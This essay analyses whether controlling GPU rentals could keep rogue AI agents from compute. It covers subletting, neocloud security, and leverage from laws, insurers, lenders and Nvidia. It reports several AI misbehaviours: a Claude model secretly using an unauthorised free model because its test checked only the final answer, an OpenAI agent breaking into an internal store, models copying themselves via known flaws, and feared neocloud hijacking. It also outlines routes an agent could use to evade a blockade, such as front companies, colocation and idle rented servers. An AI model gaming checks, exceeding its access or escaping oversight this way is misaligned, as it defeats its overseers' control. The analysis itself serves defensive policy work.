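Bankruptcies among hosts also make a blockade harder to enforce. A liquidator may sell a host's servers to several buyers, and the records of who used them may not go with the machines. Some buyers will use the servers themselves instead of renting them out. A blockade depends on a host being able to end a rental, and an agent that owned a server through a front company would have no host. It would need only space, electricity and an internet connection, which ordinary data centres sell to customers who bring their own servers. At the March 2026 price of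 $1,900 each, eight used A100s cost about $15,200, not counting the server around them, which is only about 30% more than a month's rent for an eight-GPU H100 server at $2 per GPU-hour.

A glut helps enforcement in one way, because a government could buy up the spare capacity cheaply. If 50,000 H100s stood idle, renting them all for a year would cost about $880 million at $2 per GPU-hour, compared with $3.5 billion at $8. The government could lend them to universities and other customers it had already checked. It could also buy bankrupt hosts' machines before they were dispersed. At half the original price, 1,000 H100s would cost about $18 million.

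If a government bought spare capacity to keep it from rogue agents, it would encourage hosts to create more, as the expectation of state customers did in China. A standing offer to rent every idle GPU would also raise the market price, which would attract more resellers. An agent needs so little capacity that the government would have to buy almost all the spare capacity to stop it.

Paying hosts to refuse doubtful customers would cost far less. Paying idle hosts $8,640 for each 30-day server rental they turn away would cost under $9 million for 1,000 refusals. But a host with empty machines could then earn money by inventing doubtful customers, so somebody would have to check that the refused applicants existed.

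### Subletting in a shortage

A shortage removes many of a rogue agent's chances to rent GPUs, because hosts can choose among tenants. Even if hosts choose mainly on price, prepayment and contract length, a company with no history will struggle to compete.

The agent could instead try to sublet from a tenant. A company that signed a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 could have sublet the machines in August 2026 at about $2.69, making a profit of about $46,000 a month on eight servers. Tenants also sublet in a glut, but usually to recover part of a loss. A company that had agreed to pay $3.05 in early 2023 and sublet at $2 lost about a third of its rent.

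It is unclear whether a glut or a shortage produces more subletting. A glut leaves more tenants with machines they don't need, while a shortage gives even tenants who need their machines a reason to fit their work onto fewer servers and rent out the rest. SemiAnalysis reports hearing about subletting in 2026 but gives no numbers. Tenants in 2026 could at least be careful about whom they sublet to, since others were waiting for the machines.

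Subletting also happens openly at the top of the market. SemiAnalysis says hyperscalers commonly sign long contracts with neoclouds and resell the computing to AI laboratories. The neocloud can borrow more cheaply because of the hyperscaler's excellent credit rating, and the hyperscaler takes a share of the revenue. Everyone in such a deal knows who the final user is, but the practice makes a blanket ban on subletting unrealistic. A blockade would therefore have to require tenants to identify their subtenants, as Egan and Heim proposed.

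A host may already have some of the information it would need. When SemiAnalysis researchers tested one provider in 2026, its monitoring system contained separate entries for the customers of resellers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) calls these customers "tenants of tenants". Such records could show a host that a customer was subletting without having said so, though they don't prove who the subtenant is.

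High rents may not keep out the most capable agents either. In his newsletter, Clark summarises an argument by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that computing could become more than ten times as expensive. Patel argues that AI is cheap today partly because it can't do much of what the best human workers do, and that once it can, buyers with the most valuable uses will outbid the rest. A rogue agent able to do such work could earn more as rents rose, so a shortage caused by useful AI would mainly price out the less useful agents. Patel expects the shortage to end eventually, when robots can build chips and data centres cheaply.

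### More reason to steal

Stealing a GPU saves an agent more money when rents are high. Agents that have not gone rogue can also run out of computing power during a task, which gives them a reason to steal it.

In a commentary on a 2026 METR report, Robert Wiblin describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using an older model, GPT-3.5, but its account had no credit left. Claude noticed that the test checked only the final answer, so it found a free AI model online and used that instead. Wiblin thinks limits like this are the main reason models in mid-2026 might start unauthorised copies of themselves, because extra computing makes them more likely to finish the task.

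A shortage could make this more common if developers responded to high rents by giving each agent a smaller budget, but that link is a guess. Budget limits also stop agents. Nanos and colleagues report that on May 8, 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an internal software store and found that it could leave files there, but then used up its budget and stopped. Other agents found the opening four days later and turned the store into a message board.

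### Could an agent take over a neocloud?

According to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*, Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in a short post that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and that the next agents to go rogue successfully will try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to improve their security substantially and asked companies with strong security models to help.

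MindStudio, a software company, paraphrases the post without quoting it, so Sutskever's own wording may have been more cautious. The article's supporting arguments are mostly MindStudio's. The company argues that a neocloud offers what an escaped agent needs, with weaker defences than a hyperscaler. It also cites the investor Sarah Guo, who has observed AI start-ups of all kinds becoming neoclouds.

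Tests by Nanos and colleagues support the claim about weak security. From April to July 2026, they examined 32 clusters at 25 providers. At several providers, they could see information about other customers, including banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency. In the worst case, one customer could have run commands on another's machines, which the researchers demonstrated using two of their own accounts.

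Every flaw the researchers used was already public, some for more than three years. One provider's software was more than two years out of date, and even a highly rated provider ran an outdated driver in one of its systems. The researchers told every provider what they had found, and all of them made repairs before a 90-day deadline. Those flaws have therefore probably been fixed, but nothing suggests that the many hosts outside the sample were any more secure.

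In Palisade Research's tests, open-weight models copied themselves by exploiting old security flaws. The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, an interview with Palisade's Jeffrey Ladish, adds that such models can't yet find unknown flaws. Unlike Palisade's targets, a neocloud also has staff who may notice an intruder.

*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists recent breaches at Lightning AI, which merged with the GPU host Voltage Park in January, and at Fireworks, which runs models for customers including Cursor, Notion and Uber. It argues that neoclouds and companies that run models have become targets because of Anthropic's efforts to stop others from copying its models. If so, the attackers were probably after data or access to models. The list doesn't attribute either breach to a rogue agent.

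*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape from other rogue activity that people often confuse with it. Agents have already broken out of the systems meant to contain them and into other companies' systems, but full escape was still hypothetical in October 2026. A neocloud takeover of the sort Sutskever describes would combine a break-in with a lasting escape.

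If a rogue agent did hijack servers, vetting customers would be useless, because a hijacker never applies to be one. A single flaw in the system that controls a cluster could also give the agent many machines at once. But the host would want to remove it, because unlike a paying customer, it would be taking capacity that the host could sell. The host could cut it off as soon as somebody noticed.

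That advantage is weakest when the stolen machine is rented to a customer who isn't using it. The host still receives its rent, and the customer may not look at the server for days. During the shortage of 2026, customers kept renting idle machines for fear of losing them. Nanos and colleagues could read one provider's monitoring system, which showed many idle GPUs. This is thin evidence, since it covers one provider at one moment, but it shows that GPUs can sit unused while other customers are looking for them.

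### Do thin margins explain weak security?

A common explanation for poor security at neoclouds is that they can't afford better. Hillier argues in a short comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that a price war on rents leaves less money for managing risk. Many small neoclouds lack even basic security certificates.

But SemiAnalysis did its tests during a shortage, when hosts could raise prices and demand payment in advance. If thin margins were the main cause of weak security, security should have been improving by then. The researchers had found a similar flaw at one provider in November 2025, soon after H100 contract prices reached their low. The 2026 tests were much more thorough, so comparing them with the earlier finding doesn't show whether security got better or worse.

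High rents don't always mean high profits, either. A host that had signed long contracts in 2025 was still collecting the old rents in mid-2026, and many neoclouds were spending more cash than they earned. Some of the weaknesses may date from the glut. Software more than two years out of date in mid-2026 must have been released by mid-2024, and a host that saved money on the design of its network then would have had to rebuild it later. So thin margins may have contributed to the weaknesses even though the tests took place when rents were high.

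But many of the repairs were cheap. SemiAnalysis's free audit takes a few minutes, and providers fixed several problems by changing a setting or installing an update. A lack of money explains an understaffed security team better than it explains a failure to set a password-like key.

Haste may be a better explanation. One provider blamed that missing key on its rush to hand over the machines. The customers were the testers, so this doesn't prove that paying customers were treated the same way. But a host whose machines are booked before they are installed has good reason to hurry. The newcomers Guo describes would also be learning to run a cloud during the shortage.

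Updates cost more in a shortage too. If a host has rented out all its machines, taking 1,000 H100s offline for eight hours at $2.95 per GPU-hour would lose it about $23,600 in rent, whereas a host with idle machines can update those for almost nothing. Hosts had time to fix their systems during the glut, and some had the money to do it during the shortage, but many seem not to have done so in either period.

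### What could bind small hosts?

Legal penalties give hosts a reason to turn away dangerous customers in any market, but current American rules mostly concern China and foreign hackers. The Center for AI Safety reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress after the Hugging Face attack, would require certain developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their AI systems. A developer can do that on its own servers, but only the host can switch off an agent running a copied model on somebody else's machine, and the bill leaves hosts out.

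National laws also don't bind hosts abroad. Suppose 60 of the 75 hosts obeyed a law perfectly, while the other 15 were abroad and each had a 10% chance of admitting the agent. The agent would have a 79% chance of getting in, almost the same as if each of the 75 had a 2% chance of admitting it. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) calls all attempts to control AI futile, because most apply only within one country and don't affect models that people run themselves. The first objection is harder to answer than the second, since a blockade would reach models that people run on rented machines. But "futile" is too strong for a blockade, because delaying an agent by a few months has some value.

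Insurance could influence hosts that fines don't, such as those close to bankruptcy. If a suspicious customer had a 0.5% chance of causing a $1 million loss, an insurer would have to charge about $5,000 to cover it, while a host with only $50,000 left would expect to lose just $250. Having to pay that premium in advance would give the host a reason to refuse the customer. But insurers have almost no record of losses from rogue agents to base prices on, and a host that pays the same premium whatever it does has less reason to be careful. Small hosts would skip the insurance unless somebody required it.

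Hosts borrow against their long contracts, so lenders could make proper checks and basic security a condition of the loan. There is some evidence that financial pressure works. When providers ignored or disputed the findings of Nanos and colleagues, the researchers informed the providers' investors and their current and prospective customers, and they report a good outcome every time. But if a host can't make its next payment, its lender may prefer a doubtful tenant to an empty server. Lenders also have no leverage over resellers with no debt.

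Large customers also have leverage. According to Nanos and colleagues, security chiefs at AI laboratories increasingly take part in negotiations with neoclouds. A bank or laboratory that shares a network with strangers has reason to care who they are, and could ask the host to vet them. But the leading laboratories mostly take whole servers for themselves instead and restrict the host's access to them. This protects their models from other tenants and the host's employees, but it also prevents the host from seeing what runs on those machines.

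Marketplaces could do the most about small resellers, because one check can cover many sellers. If the agent could reach the 75 hosts only through five marketplaces, and each had a 2% chance of admitting it, its chance of getting in would fall from 78% to about 10%. Marketplaces can also discipline suppliers. Nanos and colleagues report that OpenRouter removed 125 listings in November, after an outside check found that some companies were breaking their promise to delete users' data.

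However, OpenRouter's users wanted that promise kept. Few renters would complain that a GPU marketplace was admitting too many other renters, so the marketplace would need a different reason to act. It also has the most power over hosts in a glut, when they depend on it for customers. In a shortage, a host that dislikes the rules can find renters without the marketplace.

Chip suppliers have more power in a shortage, when hosts compete for new machines. Nvidia could give priority to hosts that vet their customers and keep their software up to date. It already runs a programme that gives members early notice of security flaws, and Nanos and colleagues urge every neocloud to join. Conditions attached to the $500 billion financing package that Nvidia arranged in 2026 could also bind a large part of the industry for years, whatever happens to rental prices.

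Nvidia profits from having many hosts that buy many chips, so it would probably turn hosts away only under government pressure. It also has little leverage over a host that already has its machines and wants no more, and in a glut much of the market is in that position. Nor does it have much leverage over a tenant who sublets a server and has never bought a chip.
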